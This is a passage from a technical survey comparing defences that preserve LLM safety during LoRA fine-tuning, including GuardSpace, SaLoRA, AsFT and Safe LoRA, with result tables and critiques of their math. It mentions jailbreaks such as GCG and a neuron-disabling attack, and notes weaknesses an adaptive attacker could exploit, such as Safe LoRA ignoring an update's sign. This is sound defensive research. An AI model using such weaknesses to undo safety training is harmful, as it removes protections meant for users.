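| NeuronGuard | Customer's or safety's, at random | Yes, with weight 1 | A batch from 750 harmful prompts |

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with the defence to label film reviews, the attack success rate was at most 1% for five jailbreaks and 4% for NeuroStrike, the attack that disables neurons. Without a defence, NeuroStrike succeeded 89% of the time. Accuracy on the review task was 92% with the defence and 93% without. Across three models and four tasks, the defence lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 points, with the largest drop for Qwen on mathematics.

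Gao and colleagues are the only ones of the three groups to report a run with the same safety loss and no projection. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs:

| Variant | Attack rate, GCG jailbreak | Attack rate, NeuroStrike | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, no projection | 13 | 80 | 59 |
| Both gradients projected | 16 | 22 | 66 |
| One gradient projected at random | 1 | 4 | 92 |

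Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence that projection matters, since the plain sum was worse on both safety and the task. But the size of the gap is hard to reconcile with the algebra. Averaged over the coin toss, NeuronGuard's update is exactly halfway between the plain sum and the version with both gradients projected, so one would expect its results to be close to theirs. Instead, its accuracy is 26 points above the better of the two. The coin toss adds some noise to training, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

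Gao and colleagues project only one gradient to avoid shrinking the update. But for gradients of equal length, projecting both gives a shorter update than projecting one when the cosine between them is below about −0.78, and a longer update when the conflict is milder.

An accuracy of 59% on a task with two possible answers is close to guessing, which suggests that the plain sum failed, perhaps because the safety loss outweighed the task loss. A lower safety weight might have prevented this. Gao and colleagues varied the weight only with projection, where weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave accuracies of 93%, 92% and 89%. Repeating those runs without projection would show whether a plain sum with a tuned weight could match NeuronGuard.

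## Keeping a task adapter from changing responses to harmful prompts

SafeGrad and SPF compute a safety gradient at every training step. A provider that trains a LoRA adapter can instead build a fixed constraint once, from the original model. The adapter adds $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix $W$. $A$ multiplies the layer's input, and $B$ turns the result into an addition to the layer's output. A projection to the right of $A$ therefore limits which inputs affect the adapter's output, and a projection to the left of $B$ limits which outputs the adapter can produce.

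### How GuardSpace builds its constraint

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, use the same null-space construction as NSPO with the roles reversed. The stored inputs come from harmful prompts, and the training data comes from the customer. Their method, GuardSpace, treats each linear layer as follows:

1. Run harmful prompts through the aligned model and store the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$.
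2. Compute $C = XX^\top$.
3. Multiply the weights by $C$ and take the singular value decomposition, $WC = U\Sigma V^\top$.
4. Freeze the components with large singular values, which contribute most to the layer's response to harmful prompts.
5. Start the adapter from the $r$ components with the smallest singular values (128 by default), multiplying by $C^{-1}$ to undo step 3. This gives $B = U_r\sqrt{\Sigma_r}$ and $A = \sqrt{\Sigma_r}\,V_r^\top C^{-1}$.
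6. Build $P = \hat Q \hat Q^\top$ from the eigenvectors of $C$ with eigenvalue zero. Subtract the starting value of $BAP$ from $W$ to get $W'$, and train $A$ and $B$ in a layer that computes $(W' + BAP)x$.

The subtraction in step 6 makes the model behave exactly as before when training starts. For any stored harmful input, $Px = 0$, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output, whatever values $A$ and $B$ take during training.

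Step 3 is needed because a small weight can account for most of the response to harmful prompts. Suppose a layer has weights $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 3)$ and harmful prompts mostly activate its first input, so that $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. Decomposing $W$ alone would rank the weight of 1 as the minor component and put it in the trainable adapter. But $WC = \mathrm{diag}(100, 3)$, which reverses the ranking, so GuardSpace freezes the weight of 1 and starts the adapter from the weight of 3. If the code counts the eigenvalue 1 of $C$ as zero, $P = \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, and training can change only the response to the second input.

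Zhang, Yang and colleagues checked this ranking by deleting up to 1,024 of the smallest components without any training. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, stayed between 1.82% and 5.15%. When they instead ranked the components by an ordinary decomposition of $W$, deleting many of them raised the rate sharply.

As with NSPO, the guarantee in step 6 is only approximate, because 520 prompts probably contain enough tokens to leave $C$ with no zero eigenvalues. The code presumably treats eigenvalues below some cutoff as zero, but the paper's equations don't include one. The adapter therefore still has some effect on responses to harmful prompts. On 180 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, the internal representations of a model trained with GuardSpace were an average distance of 1.74 from the original model's, compared with 9.71 after plain LoRA.

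### What each part contributes

The ablations remove the projection or the special starting point. Each training set contains 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Harmful scores mean the same as in SafeGrad's tests, but a different classifier, Beaver-Dam-7B, flags the answers. AG News involves sorting news articles by topic.

| Model and task | Harmful score, plain LoRA | Projection only | Starting point only | Both | Accuracy, plain LoRA | Projection only | Starting point only | Both |
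|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 56.00 | 5.20 | 52.00 | 3.60 | 23.80 | 26.20 | 28.60 | 28.00 |
| Llama-2, AG News | 17.60 | 6.00 | 58.80 | 2.40 | 64.70 | 67.30 | 91.70 | 85.60 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 60.00 | 14.80 | 61.60 | 12.40 | 40.60 | 43.60 | 50.80 | 49.00 |
| Mistral, AG News | 54.80 | 16.40 | 57.60 | 11.60 | 87.10 | 86.60 | 90.20 | 88.30 |

The projection provides almost all the safety. The starting point helps more with accuracy. It lowers the harmful score by another 2 to 5 points when combined with the projection, but gives no protection without it. Freezing the components that matter most on harmful prompts doesn't stop the layer's response to those prompts from changing, because the adapter can still add to it.

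The accuracy gains over plain LoRA are harder to interpret. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the LoRA baseline at rank 8 and GuardSpace at rank 128, so some of the gain may come from the larger adapter. The LoRA accuracy of 64.70 on AG News also looks like a mistake. The main results in the preprint, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), give 84.30 for the same setting, and 64.70 is the preprint's figure for the model before any fine-tuning.

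They also replaced $P$ with a random projection, and the attack rate on HEx-PHI stayed near 100% through all ten passes over the data. They take this as proof that the null space itself matters. But training without any projection kept the attack rate low for about six passes, and it is hard to see why removing random directions from the adapter would do so much worse than removing none. The random projection may have disturbed the model in some other way, so this control is weaker evidence than the ablation table.

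Adapter size also matters. Harmful scores stayed low with 128 to 512 components but jumped with 1,024, perhaps because the larger adapter included components that safety depends on.

### SaLoRA projects the adapter's output

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on each layer's features in Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognise harmful prompts paired with safe responses. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points after LoRA fine-tuning. SaLoRA aims to preserve those features.

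It records each layer's outputs $WX_h$ on harmful prompts with safe responses, and takes the 32 leading left singular vectors as the columns of $U_C$. The layer then computes

$$W'x + (I - U_C U_C^\top)\,BAx ,$$

where $W'$ again cancels the adapter's starting value. The matrix in front of $B$ stays fixed throughout training, so this is a true projection, like GuardSpace's, but it acts on outputs instead of inputs.

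SaLoRA protects part of the output for every input to the layer, while GuardSpace protects the whole output for some inputs. Suppose a harmful prompt produces the output $(1,0)$, which is also the direction SaLoRA protects. SaLoRA lets the adapter add $(0,5)$, which changes the output to $(1,5)$. With GuardSpace, the adapter would add nothing if the prompt were in GuardSpace's sample, but it could change both coordinates for a prompt outside the sample.

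SaLoRA also starts its adapter from the parts of $W$ most relevant to the customer's data. Without this, its accuracy on commonsense questions fell below plain LoRA's. Li and colleagues suggest that the fixed projection makes training converge less well.

For the safety tests, they trained for one pass on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with no harmful examples added. The harmful rates below are the percentages of answers that Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled unsafe.

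| Model | Before | LoRA, rank 16 | SaLoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 | SaLoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 | 3.5 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 | 31.7 | 71.7 | 36.5 |

A separate run tested task skill by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on commonsense questions. SaLoRA had higher average accuracy than LoRA over eight tests, with 62.9% against 59.2% at rank 16, 62.3% against 60.5% at rank 32, and 65.7% against 62.8% at rank 64. Harmful rates were 0.0% to 1.4% with SaLoRA and 5.8% to 8.5% with LoRA. At rank 32, the whole accuracy gain comes from HellaSwag, where SaLoRA scored 47.6 and LoRA 31.1. LoRA was slightly ahead on average over the other seven tests.

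When Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA, it did worse than every other baseline, and they left it out of their comparison. Unlike Li and colleagues, they mixed harmful examples into the training data. These examples train the model directly to comply with harmful requests, and SaLoRA restricts only 32 output directions, so the model can still learn to comply through the others. This might explain the failure, but nobody has tested it.

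### AsFT adds a penalty and uses no safety prompts

The third method does not project the update at all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, take their safety direction from the alignment matrix $d$, which is the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned base model. They then train the adapter on

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - \Pi)\,\Delta W \rVert^2, \qquad \Pi = d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top ,$$

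where $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change to the weights. $\Pi$ is a projection, but it serves only to measure how far the update strays from the alignment direction. A large enough gain on the task can still outweigh the penalty, so AsFT guarantees nothing about the response to any particular prompt. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 worked about equally well, and accuracy dropped above 10.

The formula doesn't specify whether $d$ is a matrix or a vector, and the penalty's coverage depends on which it is. If $d$ is a square, invertible matrix, $\Pi$ equals the identity and the penalty is always zero. If $d$ is one long vector, $\Pi$ keeps only one direction, out of almost 17 million for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The penalty then covers almost the whole update, which makes AsFT close to an ordinary drift penalty. The code may compute something in between.

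The evidence that the direction matters is mixed. Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move the weights before safety failed. They could move 13 times farther along the alignment direction than along a harmful direction for Llama-2, 44 times farther for Qwen-2 and 67 times farther for Gemma-2. This shows that safety is sensitive to moves in a harmful direction, but the penalty covers every direction perpendicular to $d$. A random direction in so large a space is almost perpendicular to $d$, and their plots show that moderate moves in random directions leave safety intact.

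They also found a cosine of only about 0.0006 between harmful updates and the alignment direction, and they take this as a sign that harm lies in the perpendicular directions. But two unrelated directions in a matrix with 17 million entries typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so a value this close to zero is unremarkable.

In an ablation, penalizing the part of the update along $d$ instead of the perpendicular part left harmful scores high at every $\lambda$. That would also happen if the part along $d$ were too small to matter. A penalty on the whole update, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$, would settle the question, but the ablation does not include one. Another result fits the drift-penalty explanation. Yang and colleagues also tested a variant for providers without access to the base model, which steers the update away from harmful directions estimated from harmful data. Its harmful score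 averaged 9.0 across five training-set sizes, compared with 3.2 for AsFT and 14.8 for plain LoRA. If a few harmful directions caused the damage, one would expect targeting them to work better.

### GuardSpace and AsFT against plain LoRA

GuardSpace's experiments follow the AsFT set-up, so the two methods can be compared directly. The results in the table again come from training on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Task scores are accuracy, except for dialogue summaries.

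| Model and task | Harmful score before | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace | Task score, LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 4.40 | 48.00 | 6.00 | 1.20 | 94.50 | 93.32 | 95.64 |
| Llama-2-7B, AG News | 4.40 | 17.60 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 84.30 | 84.30 | 85.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 4.40 | 56.00 | 14.40 | 3.60 | 23.80 | 26.00 | 28.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, dialogue summaries | 4.40 | 50.80 | 8.00 | 3.60 | 48.21 | 47.50 | 48.20 |
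| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 4.80 | 30.00 | 7.20 | 3.20 | 66.40 | 63.40 | 65.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 2.00 | 50.00 | 4.80 | 2.80 | 69.80 | 74.20 | 70.20 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 10.40 | 60.00 | 19.60 | 12.40 | 40.60 | 43.00 | 49.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 9.60 | 74.00 | 21.20 | 12.00 | 66.40 | 69.40 | 73.80 |

GuardSpace brought the harmful score back to roughly its original level in every row, and AsFT came close in about half of them. Unlike the other models, Gemma solved fewer mathematics problems after fine-tuning with every method in the table than the 77.2% it solved before. Mixing safety examples into the data gave the same harmful score as GuardSpace, 2.80, and kept accuracy at 76.2%.

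Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that GuardSpace made Llama-2 safer than it was before training, because its harmful scores on all four tasks are below the original model's 4.40. This is doubtful. Almost every harmful score is a multiple of 0.4, so the test probably used 250 prompts, which would make 4.40 equal to 11 unsafe answers and 3.60 equal to 9. In the preprint, the original model scored 2.40, while GuardSpace's scores were the same as in the later version. Compared with 2.40, only GuardSpace's film-review score is an improvement.

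The methods differ most when the customer's data contains many harmful examples. On GSM8K with Llama-2:

| Harmful share of data | Harmful score, LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace | Accuracy, LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.80 | 2.40 | 2.80 | 24.60 | 23.20 | 26.00 |
| 5% | 40.80 | 7.20 | 1.20 | 27.20 | 24.20 | 28.60 |
| 10% | 56.00 | 14.40 | 3.60 | 23.80 | 26.00 | 28.00 |
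| 15% | 34.00 | 15.80 | 2.80 | 22.40 | 23.20 | 22.40 |
| 20% | 60.00 | 20.80 | 2.40 | 24.60 | 24.80 | 24.40 |

GuardSpace's score barely moved, which fits a hard constraint, while AsFT's rose steadily, as expected from a penalty that the training data can outweigh. AsFT's rise depends on the task, though. On AG News, its score reached only 6.00 at a 20% harmful share, compared with 46.80 for plain LoRA. LoRA's score fell from 56 to 34 as the harmful share rose from 10% to 15%, which shows how much single runs can vary.

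GuardSpace also preserved general knowledge better than plain LoRA and AsFT. Llama-2 originally scored 46.07 on MMLU. After training on film reviews, it scored 45.79 with GuardSpace, 42.50 with plain LoRA and 40.46 with AsFT.

### Which harmful prompts build the constraint, and which test it

AsFT needs no harmful prompts, but the other two methods depend on them. Li and colleagues built SaLoRA's projection from 70% of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and tested it on the other 30%. The test prompts were new but very similar to those used to build the projection. A jailbreak test on Llama-3.1 went a little further by adding an adversarial suffix to AdvBench prompts, and SaLoRA stayed about as safe as the original model. Neither test covers kinds of harm missing from AdvBench.

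GuardSpace's tests involve a bigger change of data. It uses 520 AdvBench prompts for the starting point and 520 prompts from another collection for the projection, while the main tests use BeaverTails. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call that other collection RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of sentence openings from the web, but their citation and download link both lead to SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The two would produce quite different activations, so anyone reproducing the results should find out which one they used.

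With 120 prompts, GuardSpace's harmful score on GSM8K was 24.8. With 220 to 520 prompts, it was between 3.6 and 5.2, and accuracy changed little. The choice of prompt collection mattered less than the number of prompts. Projections built from AdvBench, OR-Bench, RealToxicityPrompts (it is unclear which data this was) and a mixture all gave lower harmful scores than AsFT.

Results on other test collections were less uniform. After GSM8K training with GuardSpace, Llama-2's harmful score was 4.12 on OR-Bench, 18.79 on HEx-PHI and 2.32 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements about minority groups. AsFT scored 23.66, 12.73 and 7.95, so by this measure it was safer than GuardSpace only on HEx-PHI. By attack success rate, GuardSpace was far safer on HEx-PHI, at 3.33% against 13.64%. The two measures disagree badly on HEx-PHI even before fine-tuning, as the original model had a harmful score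 of 15.15 but an attack success rate of 1.52%.

Only Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a held-out category of harm. They built the projection from 520 ToxiGen prompts about gender and sexuality, race and nationality, and religion, and tested on 340 prompts about disability. GuardSpace's harmful score was 0.59, the same as the original model's, while AsFT scored 3.82 and plain LoRA 34.41. They conclude that the projection generalizes to unseen kinds of attack, but the held-out prompts are still hostile statements about a group of people, and only the group has changed. Testing the same projection on requests for help with weapons or fraud would show much more about how far the protection extends.

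## Projecting a finished adapter with Safe LoRA

GuardSpace, SaLoRA and AsFT all change how an adapter trains. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a repair for providers that receive already-trained adapters. It needs no safety prompts, only the weights of the adapter and of two versions of the model, one from before alignment and one from after.

Safe LoRA estimates a subspace that Hsu and colleagues treat as safe, keeps the part of the update inside it, and discards the rest. SafeGrad and SaLoRA do the opposite, removing the part of the update that lies along protected directions.

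### The procedure

A "layer" here means one weight matrix with an adapter. Hsu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks, which makes 64 layers. Each layer goes through five steps:

1. Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment matrix, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$.
2. Compute $C = VV^\top / \lVert V \rVert_F$, where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries.
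3. Multiply the adapter's weight change $\Delta W = BA$ by $C$ to get $C\,\Delta W$.
4. Compute a similarity score, the cosine between $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$ with each matrix treated as one long vector.
5. If the score is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Because $C\,\Delta W = (CB)A$, the code only has to overwrite $B$, and the adapter keeps its rank.

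The aligned model is normally the published chat version, and the unaligned one is the base model it came from. Hsu and colleagues got almost the same results when the unaligned model was instead a chat model they had fine-tuned on harmful examples. They use the base model by default, although the difference between the two models then includes what the chat model learned about following instructions as well as safety.

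Their theory starts from a different matrix, the exact projector

$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

Safe LoRA introduced $C$ as a faster approximation of $\hat C$. On an Nvidia H100, computing $\hat C$ for a layer took 2.17 seconds and computing $C$ took 0.0086 seconds. This saves only a little over two minutes for 64 layers, and a provider would do the computation just once for each pair of models.

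Researchers appear to use the fast version. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) followed the official code repository when rerunning the method, and builds $C$ as in step 2. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the released code's default threshold as 0.5.

### What the two formulas compute

The algebra in this part is analysis and does not come from Hsu and colleagues.

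$\hat C$ is the formula behind AsFT's penalty, and it has the same problem. It projects onto the column space of $V$, the set of output vectors that $V$ can produce. If $V$ has full row rank, that set contains every possible output, so $\hat C$ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. All 64 matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2 are square. For a square $V$, $\hat C$ is the identity whenever it is defined, because the inverse $(V^\top V)^{-1}$ exists only if $V$ has full rank.

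But Hsu and colleagues got an effect from the exact projector. After training on purely harmful data, the model's harmfulness score was 1.18 with $\hat C$ and 4.66 with the untreated adapter, so the matrix they computed was not the identity. Rounding error is one possible reason. Forming $V^\top V$ squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, so a ratio of 3,000 becomes 9 million, which is about the limit of what single precision can resolve. The code might also use a pseudoinverse, which treats tiny singular values as zero. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), a related method that deletes suspect layers, specifies a pseudoinverse in the same formula. If the code does use one, $\hat C$ would be a true projector onto the directions where $V$ has larger singular values, but its effect would depend on a cutoff that isn't in the formula.

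$C$ is not a projector. A projector keeps some directions at full size and sets the rest to zero, but $C$ multiplies the update along each of $V$'s left singular vectors by $\sigma_i^2 / \lVert V \rVert_F$, where $\sigma_i$ is the matching singular value. For example, if $V$ is a 2×2 matrix with singular values 0.08 and 0.06, then $\lVert V \rVert_F = \sqrt{0.0064 + 0.0036} = 0.1$, and the two factors are 0.064 and 0.036. The exact projector would leave an update to this layer unchanged, while $C$ shrinks it to between 3.6% and 6.4% of its size.

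The factors also grow in proportion to the size of $V$. If alignment training had moved the weights ten times as far in the same directions, they would be 0.64 and 0.36. Since the squared singular values add up to $\lVert V \rVert_F^2$, the factors add up to $\lVert V \rVert_F$. For a square matrix, the average factor equals the root-mean-square entry of $V$. If alignment changed a typical weight by 0.001 (an assumed figure), the average factor would be 0.001. A few directions could have much larger factors. If $V$ had only one nonzero singular value, its factor in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would be about 4. Unless an adapter's update lies mostly along $V$'s strongest directions, replacing a layer's update with its projection comes close to deleting the adapter in that layer.

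The similarity score in step 4 ignores this rescaling, because a cosine does not depend on length. In the 2×2 example, take the singular vectors as coordinates and let the update be $(1,1)$. $C$ turns it into $(0.064, 0.036)$, which is 5% as long, but the score is 0.96. In fact no update to this layer can score lower than 0.96. The lowest possible score for two singular values is

$$\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

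so any threshold of 0.9 or less would pass every adapter, however harmful. If the singular values were 0.08 and 0.008 instead, the update $(0.1, 1)$ would score 0.20. A threshold of 0.35 would then replace it with $(0.008, 0.0008)$, less than 1% of its original length. A given threshold can therefore be strict for one model and meaningless for another.

The score also doesn't depend on the update's sign. An update of $-0.1V$, which partly undoes alignment training, scores the same as $+0.1V$, which extends it. The exact projector would leave both unchanged. This may rarely matter for ordinary harmful data, since AsFT found almost no overlap between harmful updates and the alignment direction. It could matter if a customer knows about the defence, and Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers might adapt to a published method.

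### The 2024 results on Llama-2 and Llama-3

Hsu and colleagues used three measures. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of answers to prohibited requests from 1 (safest) to 5. They counted an attack as successful if a keyword search found no refusal phrase in the answer. To measure general skill, they had GPT-4 grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, from 1 to 10.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples and then replaced all 64 layers. SafeInstr and BEA also appeared in SafeGrad's tests, BEA under the name BESA.

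| Method | Llama-2 MT-Bench | Llama-2 harmfulness | Llama-2 attack rate (%) | Llama-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 harmfulness | Llama-3 attack rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.31 | 1.058 | 3.03 | 5.18 | 1.097 | 7.27 |
| Plain LoRA | 4.54 | 4.66 | 95.76 | 5.85 | 4.637 | 94.85 |
| SafeInstr | 5.74 | 1.064 | 1.21 | 5.82 | 1.11 | 3.64 |
| BEA | 5.87 | 1.203 | 7.58 | 6.89 | 1.31 | 10.91 |
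| Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 1.055 | 3.03 | 5.05 | 1.10 | 6.36 |

On both models, Safe LoRA scores almost the same as the model before fine-tuning. That is a good outcome when the data contains nothing worth learning, but setting the adapter to zero would achieve it too, so these scores alone don't show whether $C$ steered the adapter toward safety or simply cancelled it.

Several other results also look as if the projection cancelled the fine-tuning. On Llama-3, the harmful adapter had raised the MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA removed both the gain and the harm. Hsu and colleagues also trained all of Llama-2's weights on the harmful examples and applied $C$ to the change in weights, and the attack rate was again 3.03%. When they compared the two projection matrices on the Alpaca instructions, the MT-Bench score was 6.35 with $C$ and 6.30 with $\hat C$, compared with 6.31 for the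 original model.

The Safe LoRA paper measures how far projection moved the weights, using a similarity figure that falls as the distance grows. The figure was 0.45 for Llama-2's harmful adapter and 0.80 for its Alpaca adapter, which the paper interprets as a sign that the harmful data had pushed the model in an unsafe direction. Adapter size also affects the distance, because if $C$ shrinks an update almost to nothing, the distance is roughly the length of the update. But size is not an obvious explanation here, since the Alpaca run had about 500 times as many steps, which would ordinarily produce the larger adapter. The ratio of $\lVert C\,\Delta W \rVert$ to $\lVert \Delta W \rVert$ in each layer would show directly how much projection shrinks the update, regardless of the update's size.

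The second experiment is more informative because the data included a real task. Hsu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogues to summarize with the 100 harmful examples. A threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 layers on Llama-2, and they replaced about 35% of the layers on Llama-3. Rouge-1 measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Training data | Method | Llama-2 Rouge-1 | Llama-2 attack rate (%) | Llama-3 Rouge-1 | Llama-3 attack rate (%) |
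|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before fine-tuning | 34.00 | 3.03 | 28.66 | 6.36 |
| Dialogues only | Plain LoRA | 49.57 | 9.70 | 49.04 | 7.27 |
| Dialogues only | Safe LoRA | 50.96 | 3.94 | 47.64 | 6.97 |
| Dialogues and harmful | Plain LoRA | 50.66 | 45.45 | 49.37 | 20.61 |
| Dialogues and harmful | SafeInstr | 50.21 | 10.30 | 48.92 | 8.48 |
| Dialogues and harmful | BEA | 49.89 | 14.55 | 49.97 | 10.91 |
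| Dialogues and harmful | Safe LoRA | 49.79 | 8.79 | 49.04 | 10.30 |

On Llama-2, Safe LoRA cut the attack rate from 45.45% to 8.79% and lowered Rouge-1 by less than one point. It clearly didn't cancel the whole adapter, since it left 57 layers untouched and the summaries stayed far better than the original model's. But it may have cancelled the adapter's updates in the seven layers where it replaced them. Setting those updates to zero would show whether the direction of $C\,\Delta W$ contributes anything, but Hsu and colleagues don't report that test.

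The gains on Llama-3 were smaller. Fine-tuning had done less damage, and SafeInstr gave a lower attack rate than Safe LoRA. When the fine-tuning data was harmless, Safe LoRA lowered Rouge-1 by 1.4 points and the attack rate by 0.3 points. The percentages fit a test of 330 prompts, in which case 0.3 points is one prompt. Safe LoRA replaced more layers in Llama-3, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker alignment. Different singular values in the two models' alignment matrices could also explain this, because those values determine which layers score low.

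Safe LoRA did worst on Gemma fine-tuned on the same mixture of dialogues and harmful examples. It cut the attack rate from 93.33% to 32.42%, which was better than BEA's 50%, but Rouge-1 dropped from 49.95 to 46.49.

On Llama-2, the protection held as the harmful share of the data grew. With 10%, 30% and 50% harmful data, attack rates were 18.18%, 66.67% and 80.91% for plain LoRA, and 12%, 8.79% and 10.30% for Safe LoRA. Hsu and colleagues replaced 7, 18 and 34 layers, respectively. If they chose those numbers knowing the harmful share, a provider could not do the same, because it would not know that share. Plain LoRA's 18.18% at 10% harmful data is also well below the 45.45% in the main results for what appears to be the same setting, so single runs can differ a lot.

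### Reruns on newer models

Djuhera and colleagues reran Safe LoRA on four models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. Their check is only partly independent, because some of them and one of Hsu's colleagues work at IBM Research. They fine-tuned on harmless data, either GSM8K or the biomedical questions of PubMedQA. Llama-Guard-3-8B again provides the harmful score, here for answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests. SafeMERGE is their own method.

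| Model and task | Harmful score before | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Task accuracy, plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 5.00 | 27.80 | 10.20 | 7.50 | 27.37 | 26.15 | 26.96 |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 5.00 | 12.50 | 10.70 | 8.10 | 72.60 | 71.40 | 72.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 11.30 | 28.30 | 15.10 | 8.80 | 78.24 | 77.90 | 78.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 11.30 | 23.50 | 16.70 | 9.10 | 78.80 | 78.30 | 79.00 |
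| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 18.20 | 25.30 | 22.30 | 8.20 | 70.13 | 74.37 | 72.90 |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 18.20 | 26.00 | 19.50 | 8.50 | 79.60 | 82.80 | 80.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 14.20 | 22.10 | 19.40 | 10.10 | 77.00 | 78.10 | 78.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 14.20 | 20.20 | 17.10 | 11.10 | 78.80 | 79.10 | 79.50 |

Safe LoRA lowered the harmful score in every setting but never brought it back to the original level. It repaired between 24% of the damage (Llama-2 on PubMedQA) and 83% (Qwen-2 on PubMedQA). Mixing 2,500 safety examples into the training data gave a lower harmful score than Safe LoRA in seven of the eight settings. Safe LoRA kept task accuracy within about a point of plain LoRA's on the Llama models and raised it by 3 to 4 points on Qwen-2. The gain might come from reduced overfitting, since Safe LoRA shrinks part of the adapter, but Djuhera and colleagues don't test this. On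 a set of telecommunications questions, Safe LoRA lowered Qwen-2.5's accuracy by four points.

They tuned the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. Raising it put more layers below the threshold, which improved safety but lowered task accuracy. For the telecommunications tasks they chose values from 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the model, about twice the 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues had used for Llama-2. They followed common practice and tuned on the test prompts, because the harmful-prompt collections have no separate validation set. This tends to make any method with a tunable setting look better than it is.

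The choice of reference models mattered less. For Qwen-2, they built the subspace once with the base model and once with a model that had extra safety training on 500 examples, and most of the projections were the same. They are less clear about whether an ordinary instruction-tuned model is a good enough reference. They call such models already well aligned, but a few sentences later they write that an off-the-shelf one is not sufficient.

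Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the default threshold of 0.5 on two smaller models, which they had trained on 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. On Gemma-3-4B, Safe LoRA cut the attack rate from 48.85% to 4.04% without reducing instruction following. On Llama-3.2-3B, the rate was 60.58% without Safe LoRA and 62.12% with it. This reverses the pattern from 2024, when Llama-2 gave the best results and Gemma the worst. They also tried a threshold of 0.35, which selected very few layers. Both observations would be expected if the score depends on each model's singular values, but nobody seems to have published those values alongside the results.

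*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) gives another weak result for Safe LoRA, in a comparison of methods that repair an adapter after training. Safe LoRA removed 24.8% of its adapter's initial attack success rate, leaving it at 53.71%. The paper's own method, NeWTral, removed 85.4%, using a separate correction for each adapter and no estimate of a safety subspace.

### Merging or soft shrinking instead of projection

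SafeMERGE uses the same matrix $C$ and the same similarity score as Safe LoRA, but only to decide which layers need repair. The provider first trains a second adapter on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. Each layer that scores below the threshold then becomes a weighted average,

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}} ,$$

with $\alpha$ usually between 0.6 and 0.9. Take the update $(0.1, 1)$, which $C$ shrank to $(0.008, 0.0008)$, and suppose the safety adapter's update is $(0.5, 0.2)$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the merged update is $(0.18, 0.84)$. Most of what the task taught this layer survives, whereas Safe LoRA would have removed nearly all of it.

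SafeMERGE had a lower harmful score than Safe LoRA in all eight settings, and on every model except Llama-2 its score was also lower than the model's score before fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging instead of projecting, because SafeMERGE also adds new safety training. The safety adapters were very safe on their own (the best one for Llama-2 scored 1.3 on DirectHarm), so some of that safety would carry over under almost any averaging rule. SafeMERGE also loses Safe LoRA's main convenience, since it needs safety data and a training run. Djuhera and colleagues found that the same safety adapter can be used for every later task, so that training doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

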